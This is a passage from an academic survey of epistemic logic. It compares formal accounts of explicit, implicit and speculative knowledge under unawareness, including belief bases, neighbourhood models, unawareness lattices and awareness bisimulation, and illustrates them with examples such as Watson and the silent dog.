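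That is a good account of being reminded but a weak account of inference, as they partly admit. They say one might think that the real act is the richer one of drawing the inference, but in their analysis considering the conclusion gives "the last little push". Nora has already had that push, because she is considering the diagonal. By a law of their own logic, considering something twice has the same effect as considering it once, so their definition leaves no further step for her to take.

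They do make these actions more realistic in one respect. If Nora considers p and the change is public, her assistant automatically comes to know implicitly that she is aware of p, although thinking is private. So they define a private version in which only the thinker can tell that anything has happened, and everyone else believes that nothing has. Because those beliefs are false, the operator I must stand for belief in this version, not knowledge. They also allow for unconscious neglect, in which someone stops being aware of p but still implicitly believes that she is aware of it.

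### The mathematician and Frege

Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, gives up the definition because of the missing inference. In his example, a mathematician actively holds all the axioms of second-order Peano arithmetic to be true, which is possible because there are finitely many. She is trying to find out whether a sentence φ is provable from them. If φ is provable, the conjunctive definition implies that she explicitly believes it, since it follows from axioms she believes and she has it in mind. Yet she is still trying to find out whether to believe φ.

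Giordani argues more generally that, under the definition, anyone who is aware of a logical truth explicitly believes it. But when φ follows from the axioms, "if the axioms hold, then φ" is itself a logical truth. No one could then be aware of the question whether φ follows and still be unsure of the answer, as people must be while they work on a problem.

A defender can say that the definition was only ever meant for idealised agents. The mathematician is then no counterexample for Schipper's economists, because no agent in their models needs time to think. Giordani anticipates this reply and says that the rule fails for human agents "even if idealized", since it leaves no room for looking for the solution to a problem. That is persuasive if explicit knowledge is meant to describe what a person can use now. It is less persuasive if the aim is only to describe what a perfect reasoner with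 a given vocabulary would believe, though "explicit" is then an odd word for it.

He also raises a problem about contradictory beliefs. Gottlob Frege based his logical foundations of arithmetic partly on an axiom known as Law V, which he plainly believed before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Logics of belief often assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent, which rules out explicit belief in a contradictory proposition. Suppose we drop that assumption. If Law V is contradictory, it is false at every world, so it can be true at all of Frege's accessible worlds only if he has none. But an agent with no accessible worlds implicitly believes everything, so by the conjunctive definition Frege would have explicitly believed every sentence he was aware of, including 0 = 1. The argument applies only to belief, since nobody can know a falsehood.

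Giordani's other main argument is that the models don't fit the common explanation of implicit belief, on which a person implicitly believes whatever follows from her explicit beliefs. Take any set of worlds with any accessibility relation and any awareness sets, and pick an atomic proposition p that the agent is unaware of at w. Make p true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. She then implicitly believes p at w. The construction doesn't depend on her explicit beliefs, so p need not follow from any of them.

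Whether this is an objection depends on what we take implicit belief to be. Giordani points out that one can give up the explanation and let implicit belief be what the agent's total information supports, which is how van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada understand it. The cook can then implicitly know her phone's colour even though this doesn't follow from anything she explicitly knows.

### Explicit belief as a stored list

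Giordani's repair reverses the order of definition by defining implicit belief as what follows from explicit belief. The agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences in her *positive database*, a stored set of sentences she holds to be true. She implicitly believes whatever is true at every world where all the sentences in the database are true.

He then also defines awareness from the database. An agent is aware of φ if her database contains φ, ¬φ, or the statement that it contains neither. The mathematician's database might hold the axioms and a note that it contains neither φ nor ¬φ. She is therefore aware of φ, and φ follows from what she believes, but she doesn't explicitly believe it. If we leave out the axiom that databases are consistent, Frege's database can contain Law V without containing 0 = 1, although he still implicitly believes everything.

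The drawback is a rather rigid picture of belief. The database is the same at every world, so an agent explicitly believes the same things at every world. In the consistent version of the logic, she therefore can't be wrong about what she has left unsettled, because a note saying that she has settled neither φ nor ¬φ is true at every world or at none. Giordani says that databases could vary between worlds, but that referring to the same database from different worlds would require a more elaborate logic.

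Awareness also becomes more demanding. An agent can wonder about φ only if she has explicitly recorded it as open, and unless we add further conditions, she can believe φ ∧ ψ without being aware of φ. Finally, the theory covers belief rather than knowledge. To get knowledge, Giordani suggests either adding an operator that refers to the actual world or defining explicit knowledge as true explicit belief. The second option would count a lucky guess as knowledge.

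The belief bases of Lorini and Song work on the same principle and avoid some of these drawbacks. They build on *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, where Lorini (2018) complained that standard models treat the worlds an agent considers possible as given and do not explain where they come from. In his version, a state consists of a belief base for each agent and a list of the true atomic propositions. A state is possible for an agent if everything in her base is true there. Since bases are part of the state, they can differ between states, and agents can have beliefs about each other's bases. He also adds a *common ground*, the information that all agents share. In his example, p is in the bases of two agents and p → q is in the common ground, so both implicitly believe q, though neither base contains it.

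Nora's case shows how this works. Let m be "the sides are 9 and 12 metres", s "the squares of the sides add up to 225" and d "the diagonal is 15 metres", and take it for granted that the corners are square. Propositional logic sees no connection between the three, so her arithmetic and her geometry have to come in as premises. Her base is

{m, m → s, s → d}.

The base mentions d, and d is true at every state possible for her, so she is aware of d and implicitly believes it. But d is not in the base, so she doesn't explicitly believe it.

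We can represent her doing the sum by adding s to the base and then d. Neither addition changes what she is aware of, and neither changes which states are possible for her, since s and d were already true at all of them. Giordani draws the same distinction for databases. When an agent comes to believe something independent of her present beliefs, both her explicit and her implicit beliefs change, but when she draws a conclusion from what she already believes, only her explicit beliefs change.

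In Lorini and Song's logic, an agent is aware of p only if some sentence in her base contains p, so she can't think about a matter without explicitly believing something about it. If the assistant asks Nora about a neighbour she has never heard of, we have to put a sentence such as "either he is at home or he isn't" into her base before she can understand the question. Lorini and Song accept this consequence, though it looks awkward, and acknowledge that their logic treats mere thinking and imagining as subordinate to believing. They also point out that the conjunctive definition with atom-based awareness has the same property, since it implies that anyone aware of p explicitly believes p ∨ ¬p.

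Their language also doesn't let agents have explicit beliefs about implicit beliefs, though it does allow explicit beliefs about explicit beliefs and about awareness. So Nora can't explicitly believe that her information settles the question of the diagonal, although someone about to work out the answer on paper might think exactly that.

### Awareness-of plus awareness-that

Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada keep the conjunctive form of the definition but replace implicit knowledge with awareness *that* φ, which means having accepted φ as true. An agent explicitly knows φ when she is both aware *that* φ and aware *of* φ, in the familiar sense where awareness of a formula is built from awareness of its atoms.

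Acceptance is represented with *neighbourhood models*, which attach to each world a list of sets of worlds. A proposition corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true, and the agent has accepted φ at w if the set for φ is on the list at w. The list need not satisfy any conditions. It can include the sets for p and p → q but not the set for q, so acceptance is not closed under implication. The agent can even accept p ∧ q without accepting p.

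Implicit knowledge now means that the agent is aware of φ and would accept it after making every possible deduction. To work out what she would accept, they take the worlds common to all the sets on her list and add every set that includes all of those worlds. This gives a five-way division that Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *A formal model for Explicit Knowledge as Awareness-of plus Awareness-that*, present as a diagram. The cook and Nora provide an example of each part:

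| Has it in mind | Has accepted it | Would accept it after every deduction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | the cook: the recipe calls for garlic |
| yes | no | yes | Nora: the diagonal is 15 metres |
| yes | no | no | the cook: there is cream in the fridge |
| no | yes | yes | the cook: her phone is black |
| no | no | yes | the cook: a consequence of her phone's colour that she has never drawn |

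Only the first row is explicit knowledge, and the second is implicit knowledge. The paper calls the fourth row "disassociated" knowledge and describes the fifth as currently "unreachable".

With three atomic propositions, Nora's model has eight worlds, one for each combination of truth values. Her list at the actual world contains the sets of worlds where each of her three premises is true: m (four worlds), m → s (six) and s → d (six). The set for d also has four worlds but differs from all three, so she has not accepted d, although she is aware of it.

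For inference the authors define an action of modus ponens, the step from ξ and ξ → χ to χ. It adds the set for χ to the agent's list at those worlds where she explicitly knows both ξ and ξ → χ. Nora can use m → s to add the set for s, and after that she can use s → d to add the set for d. If she tries the second conditional before the first, nothing happens, because she doesn't yet explicitly know s. The gap that van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada found now has an inference in it:

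E(ξ → χ) → (Eξ → [modus ponens with ξ → χ] Eχ).

This holds whenever the action doesn't change the truth value of χ, which includes every χ that isn't about the agent's own mind. Becoming aware of a formula is a separate action here, and by itself it doesn't make the agent accept anything new, so reminding Nora of the question is different from her answering it.

The model does not always separate the premises from the conclusion as neatly as it does in Nora's case. Acceptance applies to sets of worlds, so an agent who accepts a sentence also accepts every logically equivalent one. The paper acknowledges this and replies that the agent may be unaware of the equivalent sentence. That solves only part of the problem. All tautologies are true at all worlds, so someone who accepts one accepts them all, and she explicitly knows every tautology she is aware of. If Giordani's mathematician had accepted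 "either it is raining or it isn't", she would therefore be unable to wonder whether "if the axioms hold, then φ" is a logical truth.

The eight worlds also include some that are mathematically impossible, such as one where the sides are 9 and 12 metres but their squares don't add up to 225. If we keep only worlds where mathematics holds, then for a floor with square corners, s (the squares add up to 225) and d (the diagonal is 15 metres) are true at exactly the same worlds. Nora then accepts d as soon as she accepts s, so her last inference is lost. The neighbourhood model therefore needs the impossible worlds to represent her calculation, while the belief base doesn't, because it stores sentences.

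Another surprising result is that an agent can explicitly know something without implicitly knowing it. Before doing the sum, Nora may explicitly know that she has not accepted d. If she made every deduction open to her, she would accept d, so "I have not accepted d" would then be false and would not be among the things she accepts. By the paper's definition, she therefore doesn't implicitly know it. This seems harmless, because it happens only with sentences about the agent's own attitudes, and explicit knowledge of ordinary facts still implies implicit knowledge of them. A more serious shortcoming is that the models don't require accepted propositions to be true. The paper leaves a notion of knowledge that requires truth to later work.

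### When a premise is out of view

All of these repairs except van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's can deny that Nora explicitly knows the diagonal, though the deduction model needs a cost limit to do so. A different test is whether an agent explicitly knows q when her information includes p and p → q, and she is aware of q but not of p.

By van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's definition, she explicitly knows the conclusion. Under their law Iφ → [+φ]Eφ, she only has to know it implicitly and consider it, so she never has to bring p to mind. Konolige's deduction model doesn't solve the problem either, because its rules apply to the whole base set and it has no way to mark a sentence in that set as one she is unaware of. If p is in the base set, she can derive q and believes it. If p is not in the base set, she lacks the information altogether, rather than having it without being aware of it.

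Giordani's databases give a better answer, since the agent doesn't explicitly believe q unless q is stored. But they can't represent the situation itself, because the agent explicitly believes everything in the database and is therefore aware of every stored premise.

Lorini and Song's belief bases have the same limitation, except for the common ground. In their example, two self-driving cars share the rule that a car must stop at a red light, and only the car near the light has "the light is red" in its base. To adapt the example, suppose the common ground contains "there is a school ahead" and "if there is a school ahead, cars must slow down", and a car's base contains only "either I must slow down or I needn't". The car is aware of the question of slowing down but not of the school. It implicitly but not explicitly believes that it must slow down, which is the right verdict. But the common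 ground contains only information that all the agents share, so it can't include a private piece of knowledge that someone has temporarily lost sight of.

The account based on awareness-of and awareness-that handles this case. Suppose the sets for p and p → q are on the agent's list, and q is the only atom in her awareness set. She has accepted both premises without having them in mind, and she has q in mind but doesn't explicitly know it. She can't infer q yet, because the modus ponens action requires explicit knowledge of both premises. If she becomes aware of p, she explicitly knows both premises and can make the inference. The account also distinguishes the two agents that the conjunctive definition does not. The one who learned q directly has the set for q on her list, and the one who could only infer it does not.

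The problem returns with implicit knowledge. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada describe implicit knowledge as what the agent can deduce from what she explicitly knows, but their formula takes the consequences of everything on her list, including what she doesn't have in mind. So the agent who is unaware of p implicitly knows q without explicitly knowing either of the premises it depends on. The account gets explicit knowledge right only because acceptance is a separate ingredient. We decide whether q is on the agent's list when we write down the model, and her accessible worlds and awareness set don't determine it.

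## Models in which agents cannot see what they are unaware of

So far, unawareness has only kept sentences out of an agent's explicit knowledge, as when the cook's awareness set excluded "my phone is black". But someone who isn't thinking about the colour of her phone can hardly use it to tell worlds apart, so a world where the phone is black and an otherwise identical world where it is red look the same to her. Unawareness would then also limit which worlds she can distinguish, and this might affect what she explicitly knows about other matters.

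Economists and logicians have both built models with this kind of blurring. Yet in most of these models, if an agent's information includes a premise she is unaware of, and she is aware of the conclusion, she still explicitly knows the conclusion. This is because of the point at which the blurring happens.

### Why a single set of worlds is not enough

Economists usually describe knowledge with events, not sentences. An event is a set of worlds, such as the set of worlds where it rains, and an agent knows an event when every world accessible to her belongs to it. One might hope to treat unawareness in the same way, as a relation between an agent and an event. Schipper reports a short proof by the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) that this can't work. They assume the following about an agent and any event X:

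1. At every world, the agent knows the event that contains all the worlds.
2. If she is unaware of X, she does not know X, and she does not know that she does not know X.
3. She never knows that she is unaware of X.
4. If she is unaware of X, she is also unaware of the event that she is unaware of X.

Suppose the agent is unaware of X at some world w, and let U be the event that she is unaware of X. By (4), she is unaware of U at w, so by (2) she does not know at w that she does not know U. But by (3), she does not know U at any world, so the event that she does not know U contains every world. She therefore does not know, at w, an event that contains every world, which contradicts (1). Hence no agent who meets all four conditions is unaware of anything.

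Fagin and Halpern's models avoid this result because their awareness function applies to sentences. The cook is aware of "there is cream or there isn't" and unaware of "my phone is black or it isn't", although both are true at every world and so correspond to the same event. Economists who wanted to keep working with events had to avoid the result in another way.

### Spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies

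Heifetz, Meier and Schipper found one in *Interactive Unawareness* (2006) and gave a logic for it in *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (2008). They use many spaces of states instead of one set of worlds. In the version with atomic propositions, each vocabulary (a set of atomic propositions) has its own space. A state makes every sentence in its own vocabulary true or false and leaves all other sentences neither true nor false, so it is not a possible world in the sense used so far. It resembles one of Levesque's partial situations, except that it never makes a proposition both true and false.

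The spaces form a lattice, so any two have a smallest space that covers both vocabularies and a largest space whose vocabulary they share. A *projection* maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express.

Schipper's example of the firm, whose owner has the lawsuit (ℓ) in mind and whose buyer has the innovation (n), shows how this works. The model now has four spaces:

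| Vocabulary | Number of states | Whose view of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| n and ℓ | 4 | the analyst's |
| ℓ only | 2 | the owner's |
| n only | 2 | the buyer's |
| neither | 1 | the view that each of them attributes to the other |

At each state, an agent has a *possibility set*, the states she considers possible. These states all lie in a single space, which is never richer than the space of the state she is in. She is aware of what that space can express, and she explicitly knows φ when φ is true at every state in her possibility set. At any of the four states in the richest space, the owner's possibility set consists of the two states in the lawsuit space, so he is aware of the lawsuit but doesn't know whether it will happen. At both of those states, the buyer's possibility set contains only the blank state, so the owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit,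 as he did in Fagin and Halpern's version.

The model takes explicit knowledge as primitive. It has no counterpart to the accessibility relation or to implicit knowledge, and awareness can be defined in terms of explicit knowledge. An agent is aware of φ exactly when she knows φ or knows that she doesn't know φ.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper impose two kinds of conditions on possibility sets. The sets must behave like the cells of an equivalence relation, as far as the change of vocabulary allows. They must also fit together across spaces, so that if we project the actual state into a poorer space, the agent gains no knowledge and loses only what the poorer vocabulary can't express.

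The model escapes the impossibility result because "she does not know U" is true only at states whose vocabulary can express X, not at every state. An agent who is unaware of X reasons in a space that lacks this vocabulary, so she can know everything that is trivially true in her own terms without knowing that she does not know U.

Economists had a further reason to prefer this approach. A model of Fagin and Halpern's kind describes the agents from outside. Schipper points out that if we showed the buyer such a model, she would read about the lawsuit and become aware of it. With the lattice, we can show her only the innovation space and the blank one, which together form a complete model of the situation as she sees it.

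### Fitting implicit knowledge to explicit knowledge

In his survey, Schipper is sceptical about implicit knowledge when unawareness means lacking a concept. He compares it to Newton announcing that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Newton lacked the evidence as well as the concepts. Some authors explain implicit knowledge as what an agent would know if she became aware of it. Schipper replies that becoming aware might change her state of mind in other ways, so that she would not then know what she had implicitly known before.

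Ten years later, Schipper helped to define implicit knowledge, which he had found so hard to interpret. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024) opens with an imaginary dinner conversation in which an economist presses a computer scientist on what implicit knowledge is. The economist complains that we could never test for it, because asking someone about a proposition makes them aware of it, so we would be testing explicit knowledge. The computer scientist suggests comparing two states of mind that differ only in awareness. The economist answers that one of Fagin and Halpern's models need not contain two such states, but the lattice always does, because projection produces such pairs.

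Belardinelli and Schipper therefore give each agent a second possibility set, which represents her implicit knowledge. This *implicit set* always lies in the same space as the actual state, so it uses the full vocabulary available there. She implicitly knows φ when φ is true throughout it. The implicit sets have to divide each space into cells, and projection has to carry cells to cells. Two more conditions connect them to her explicit knowledge:

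- *Explicit Measurability*: her explicit possibility set is the same at every state in her implicit set.
- *Implicit Measurability*: at every state she explicitly considers possible, her implicit set is the projection of her actual implicit set into her own space.

These conditions allow the same explicit knowledge to be combined with different implicit knowledge. Suppose two atomic propositions, p and q, are both true at the actual state, and the agent is aware only of p, which she explicitly knows. If her implicit set contains just the actual state, she implicitly knows q as well. If it also contains the state where p is true and q is false, she does not implicitly know whether q is true.

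The conditions do imply the conjunctive definition, and the proof is short.

1. Let w be the actual state, and let v be any state that she explicitly considers possible. Since v lies in a cell, it belongs to her implicit set at v.
2. By Implicit Measurability, her implicit set at v is the projection of her implicit set at w. So v is the projection of some state in her implicit set at w.
3. Suppose that she implicitly knows φ at w and is aware of it. Then φ is true throughout her implicit set at w, and projecting a state does not change the truth value of φ, because her vocabulary can express φ.
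4. So φ is true at v. Since v could be any state she considers possible, she explicitly knows φ.

For the converse, the other conditions guarantee that every state in her implicit set projects to one she explicitly considers possible. So if φ is true at all the states she explicitly considers possible, it is true throughout her implicit set. Eφ is therefore equivalent to Iφ ∧ Aφ, even though it isn't defined that way.

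Belardinelli and Schipper translate between the two kinds of model. To turn one of Fagin and Halpern's models into a lattice, they make a version of it for each vocabulary, link the versions by projections and derive the possibility sets. To go back, they keep only the richest space and let an agent's awareness set be the vocabulary of the space she reasons in. Both translations preserve the truth value of every sentence built with I, A and E, wherever it has one. The equivalence that Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008, and that Schipper's survey reported, covered only explicit knowledge and awareness. When implicit knowledge is added, the same axioms, including the equivalence of Eφ with Iφ ∧ Aφ, are sound and complete for both kinds of model.

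### What the equivalence assumes

This is the best formal support for the conjunctive definition. Two groups with different aims built models that look quite different, and the definition holds in both. The result covers only models in which awareness is built from atoms, agents know what they are aware of, and accessibility relations are equivalence relations. Belardinelli and Schipper say they chose these conditions because most applications use them. Such agents make no mistakes with the concepts they have, so the result doesn't apply to Nora and her unfinished sum.

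Implicit Measurability is the assumption that matters for the missing-premise case. The following small model lacks it. Suppose p and q are true at the actual state and the agent's information singles out that state, so she implicitly knows p, q and p → q. She is aware of q but not of p. Suppose also that her explicit possibility set contains both states of the q space, one where q is true and one where it is false. She then does not explicitly know q, although she is aware of it and implicitly knows it.

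If we treat every other state in the richest space in the same way, all of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's conditions hold, as do all of those that Belardinelli and Schipper add, except Implicit Measurability. That condition fails because the agent considers the state where q is false possible. Her implicit set at that state contains only the state itself, whereas the projection of her actual implicit set contains only the state where q is true.

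Belardinelli and Schipper explain Implicit Measurability by saying that an agent may implicitly know more at a higher level of awareness than she explicitly knows, but that at her own level the two are equal. That is plausible for the cook, who read about the garlic and needs nothing else to know that the recipe calls for it. It is much less plausible for an agent who can know q only through p. Critics of the conjunctive definition dispute whether her information about p should count towards what she explicitly knows about q, and Implicit Measurability assumes that it should. The equivalence therefore can't settle that dispute, although it shows that the definition doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Fagin and Halpern's formalism. Some economists have also loosened the conditions on explicit knowledge. Galanis, for example, drops the requirement that projections preserve knowledge.

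Belardinelli and Schipper also build a version that starts from implicit sets and awareness, and derives an agent's explicit possibility set by projecting her implicit set into the space she is aware of. The conclusion survives because her information about p excludes every state where q is false before the projection erases p, so q is true in every state of her explicit set.

### Two models that should look the same

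Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2013), also inspired by the lattice, kept Fagin and Halpern's models and asked when two of them look the same to an agent. Their paper, *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation*, starts from a pair of models on which the conjunctive definition seems to go wrong.

The model M has three worlds, s, t and u. Only t is accessible from s, and only u is accessible from t. The proposition p is true at all three worlds, and the agent is aware of p only at s. The model M′ is the same except that p is false at u. At t the agent is unaware of p, so she can't notice the difference at u, and t should look the same to her in both models. Since t is the only world accessible from s, they argue, s should look the same to her too.

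But take the sentence EIp, which says that she explicitly knows that she implicitly knows p.

1. Only u is accessible from t, so Ip is true at t in M and false at t in M′.
2. Only t is accessible from s, so IIp is true at s in M and false at s in M′.
3. She is aware of p at s, and therefore of Ip. By the conjunctive definition, EIp is true at s in M and false at s in M′.

So a sentence about her explicit knowledge distinguishes two situations that she supposedly can't distinguish.

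Accessibility in this example is not reflexive, so strictly the example concerns belief or some looser attitude. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore add a version with two agents, i and j, whose accessibility relations are equivalence relations. Three worlds, w, t and u, are enough. Suppose j cannot tell w from t, and i cannot tell t from u. Agent i is aware of p only at w, and j is never aware of it. Changing the truth value of p at u then changes whether, at w, i explicitly knows that j implicitly knows that i implicitly knows p.

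The problem can't arise for a single agent whose accessibility relation is an equivalence relation and who is aware of the same propositions at all the worlds she can't distinguish. For her, IIp is equivalent to Ip, so EIp is equivalent to Ip ∧ Ap, which is Ep. The cook's model is of this kind, as are the one-agent versions of the models that Belardinelli and Schipper discuss. The example therefore bears on reasoning about other people and on models with weaker introspection, but not on the simplest missing-premise case.

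Van Ditmarsch and colleagues attribute the problem to formulas in which I occurs within the scope of E, such as EIp. They make E a basic symbol instead of an abbreviation and drop I from the language, so EIp can no longer be written. The truth clause for E is unchanged, so this is still the conjunctive definition, in a language with fewer formulas.

### Awareness bisimulation

To prove that the smaller language can't distinguish M from M′, they need an exact account of when two worlds match. Logicians call a suitable matching between the worlds of two models a *bisimulation*. The ordinary kind requires matched worlds to agree on the atomic propositions, and it requires each world accessible from one to have a match accessible from the other. In an *awareness bisimulation*, the list of propositions to compare can shrink along the way. Let Q be a set of atomic propositions. World s in one model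 matches world s′ in another, relative to Q, when:

- **Atoms:** the same members of Q are true at s and s′.
- **Awareness:** each agent is aware of the same members of Q at s and s′.
- **Forth:** for each agent, every world accessible from s has a match among the worlds accessible from s′, relative only to those members of Q that the agent is aware of at s.
- **Back:** the same holds with s and s′ exchanged.

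In the three-world models, we start at s with Q = {p}. The agent is aware of p there, so we compare the two versions of t relative to {p}. They agree on p and on her unawareness of it. Since she is unaware of p at t, we compare the two versions of u relative to the empty set, and they match trivially. So s in M matches s in M′. Ordinary bisimulation does not match them, because it still compares p at u, where the two models differ.

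Van Ditmarsch and colleagues then prove (Proposition 12) that if two worlds match relative to Q, they make true the same sentences built with E and A from propositions in Q. The only interesting step is the one for Eφ. If Eφ is true at s, then φ is true at every world accessible from s. Every world accessible from s′ matches one of these relative to the propositions that the agent is aware of. These include all the propositions in φ, so φ is true there too. The converse also holds if each world has only finitely many accessible worlds.

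They regard this as a strong argument against a language with I, which they consider too rich for an agent reasoning about knowledge and awareness. I think that goes too far when there are several agents. Suppose a friend asks the cook what colour the cook's phone is, knowing that the cook isn't thinking about it. The friend presumably expects an answer because she knows that the cook implicitly knows the colour. If the cook had forgotten the colour and the friend knew this, the friend wouldn't expect an answer. But the two situations can match in every respect that an awareness bisimulation compares, since the cook is unaware of the colour in both and the comparison ignores it from then on. The language without I therefore can't express that the friend knows the cook would be able to answer.

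We can recover the difference if we let awareness change. If her friend brought the colour to mind, the cook would explicitly know that her phone is black in the situation where she remembers it, but not in the other. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues add actions of this sort to their language, as van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada had done. For plain facts, "she implicitly knows φ" then amounts to "she explicitly knows φ after becoming aware of it". Such actions also distinguish M from M′. If we make the agent aware of p at every world, EEp becomes true at s in M and remains false at s in M′. *Action models for knowledge and awareness* (van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada 2012) stated incorrectly that matching worlds agree even on sentences about what is true after such actions, and the 2013 paper corrects the error.

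### Speculative knowledge

Both papers also use awareness bisimulation to define *speculative knowledge*. An agent speculatively knows φ, written Sφ, when φ is true at every accessible world and at every world, in any model, that matches an accessible world relative to the propositions she is aware of. This means that φ holds however the facts she is unaware of turn out.

The cook speculatively knows that her phone is black or isn't black, since this is true whatever colour it is. She does not speculatively know that it is black, although she implicitly knows it, because some matching worlds contain a red phone. Speculative knowledge therefore includes trivial truths about matters the agent has never thought of, but excludes substantial ones. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues' 2012 paper gives the example of Alfred, who follows England's football team and is unaware that the rugby team also played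 yesterday. Even if England won the rugby in every world accessible to Alfred, he would not speculatively know it, because each of these worlds has a matching world that differs only in the rugby result.

An agent can also speculatively know sentences that mix propositions she is aware of with ones she is not. Suppose she is aware of q but not of p. She speculatively knows p ∨ q exactly when she explicitly knows q, because speculative knowledge of p ∨ q requires it to be true whether or not p is. One axiom in the 2013 paper treats any proposition she is unaware of as a placeholder. If she speculatively knows a sentence containing such a proposition, she also speculatively knows the result of replacing that proposition with any other sentence.

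The speculative logic also lets her reason about her own limits. If she explicitly knows q and is unaware of p, she speculatively knows that if p is false, she could not explicitly know that p and q are both true, even after becoming aware of p. She doesn't explicitly know this, because it involves p.

We can now compare three languages, each with A and one of the knowledge operators I, E and S. One language is more expressive than another if it can distinguish every pair of models that the other can, and some further pairs.

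- The language with I is more expressive than the language with E. It can define Eφ as Iφ ∧ Aφ, but the language with E can't distinguish M from M′ at s.
- The languages with E and S are equally expressive. Eφ is equivalent to Sφ ∧ Aφ, and a theorem of modal logic, uniform interpolation, makes it possible to eliminate from a speculatively known sentence the propositions that the agent is unaware of.
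- Once the languages include actions that change awareness and information, all three are equally expressive. The authors found this surprising.

The journal version, *Implicit, explicit and speculative knowledge* (2018), extends the comparison to models in which accessibility is an equivalence relation and agents know what they are aware of. All of these results concern what one can express with each operator, and they leave open which operator, if any, correctly describes the knowledge a person can use.

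### When the blurring happens

The 2012 paper defines explicit knowledge as Sφ ∧ Aφ instead of Iφ ∧ Aφ, where S is speculative knowledge, which takes the agent's unawareness into account when comparing worlds. The two definitions agree on the sentences that matter most, those that contain no knowledge operator except E and in which the agent is aware of every atomic proposition, although one might expect S to give a stricter test.

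1. Suppose that Sφ is true. Every accessible world matches itself, so φ is true at every accessible world. Since she is also aware of φ, Iφ ∧ Aφ is true.
2. Suppose that Iφ ∧ Aφ is true. Then φ is true at every accessible world. Take any world that matches one of these relative to the propositions she is aware of. By Proposition 12, φ is true there too, so Sφ is true.

The definitions can differ on φ only if φ contains I. At s in M, for example, EIp is true by the conjunctive definition. But t in M matches t in M′, where Ip is false, so the agent does not speculatively know Ip. Replacing I with S in the definition therefore gives the result van Ditmarsch and colleagues wanted for the nested example, without banning I from the language.

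Defining explicit knowledge with speculative instead of implicit knowledge makes no difference to the case of the missing premise. Suppose an agent implicitly knows p and p → q, and is aware of q but not of p. Then q is true at every accessible world. Worlds that match these relative to {q} may differ from them over p but not over q. She therefore speculatively knows q, and since she is aware of q, she explicitly knows it on either definition.

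Speculative knowledge works here as projection does in the lattice. The agent's information selects the worlds, with the help of p, and the blurring is applied to the result. The selection removes every world where q is false, and blurring over p can't bring one back. Unawareness of p could stop her from knowing q only if the blurring came before the selection. We would first move from the actual world to one that looks the same to someone who has only q in mind, where p might be false and her information different, and then ask which worlds are accessible from there. In some of these, q might be false. Kubono and Tojo's composed relation allows steps in that order.

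## Examples of a conclusion in view and a premise out of view

Whether unawareness should blur an agent's view of the worlds before or after her information selects them matters only if the conjunctive definition fails when she is unaware of a premise. The case against the definition has so far been schematic, with p for the premise and q for the conclusion. Three examples, from 2007, 2023 and 2025, make it concrete. They differ in how clear it is that the agent has the premise she is unaware of, and the 2025 example is the clearest.

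### Watson and the dog

*Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis, 2007) uses an example from a Sherlock Holmes story that economists who study unawareness often cite. Someone has stolen a horse and killed its keeper, and Holmes and Dr Watson want to know whether there was an intruder. Holmes has noticed that the dog did not bark. He also knows that if the dog did not bark, there was no intruder (Galanis calls this conditional a theorem), so he concludes that there was none. Watson has the same information and is asking the same question, but he has never thought of the dog, so he can't answer the question. If Holmes points out that the dog matters, Watson can work out the answer.

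Let p be "the dog did not bark" and q be "there was no intruder". If Watson implicitly knows p and p → q, then by the conjunctive definition he explicitly knows q before Holmes mentions the dog. Holmes's remark adds p to Watson's awareness set and leaves his information unchanged. Since Eq depends only on Iq and Aq, the definition also implies that becoming aware of p can't affect whether Watson explicitly knows q. But Galanis's central point is that it can, because greater awareness may bring knowledge of something a person was already aware of but did not know.

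The example works only if Watson already has the information. Galanis writes that once Watson is aware of the dog, he can "collect" information that was always available to him. If this means remembering that the night was quiet, Watson implicitly knew p all along and the definition gives the wrong result. If it means going back to the stable to ask, he did not implicitly know p, and the definition correctly implies that he did not know q. Galanis's other illustration is a weaker example of a missing premise. People had wondered since ancient times how the planets move, and becoming aware of Newton's theory let them explain it. But nobody before Newton had information that ruled out the theory's being false, so they did not know it even implicitly.

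Galanis's formal model is a lattice of spaces, like that of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Holmes's space has three states, because an intruder with a silent dog is impossible. Watson's space has two states, and he always considers both possible.

| State in Holmes's space | What Holmes considers possible there | Its projection into Watson's space |
|---|---|---|
| barking, intruder | both states with barking | intruder |
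| barking, no intruder | both states with barking | no intruder |
| no barking, no intruder | that state only | no intruder |

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's conditions allow Watson not to know whether there was an intruder. Belardinelli and Schipper add conditions that make explicit knowledge equivalent to implicit knowledge plus awareness, so if Watson implicitly knows that there was no intruder, he must also know it explicitly. Jing Li's model, as Galanis describes it, takes what an agent would consider possible if he were aware of everything and projects this into the space he is aware of. A fully aware Watson would consider only the state in the last row possible, so in this model too the actual Watson would know that there was no intruder.

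Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's conditions don't allow Watson's opinion of Holmes. Watson has thought of several ways in which Holmes might have found out, such as asking a police officer, and has correctly ruled them all out, so he concludes that Holmes doesn't know either. Their condition that projections preserve knowledge requires Holmes's possibility set at the state "no intruder" in Watson's space to be the projection of his set at every state that projects to it. Two states project to "no intruder". Holmes's set at one of them projects to a set containing only "no intruder", and his set at the other projects to a set containing both of Watson's states, so no single set meets the condition.

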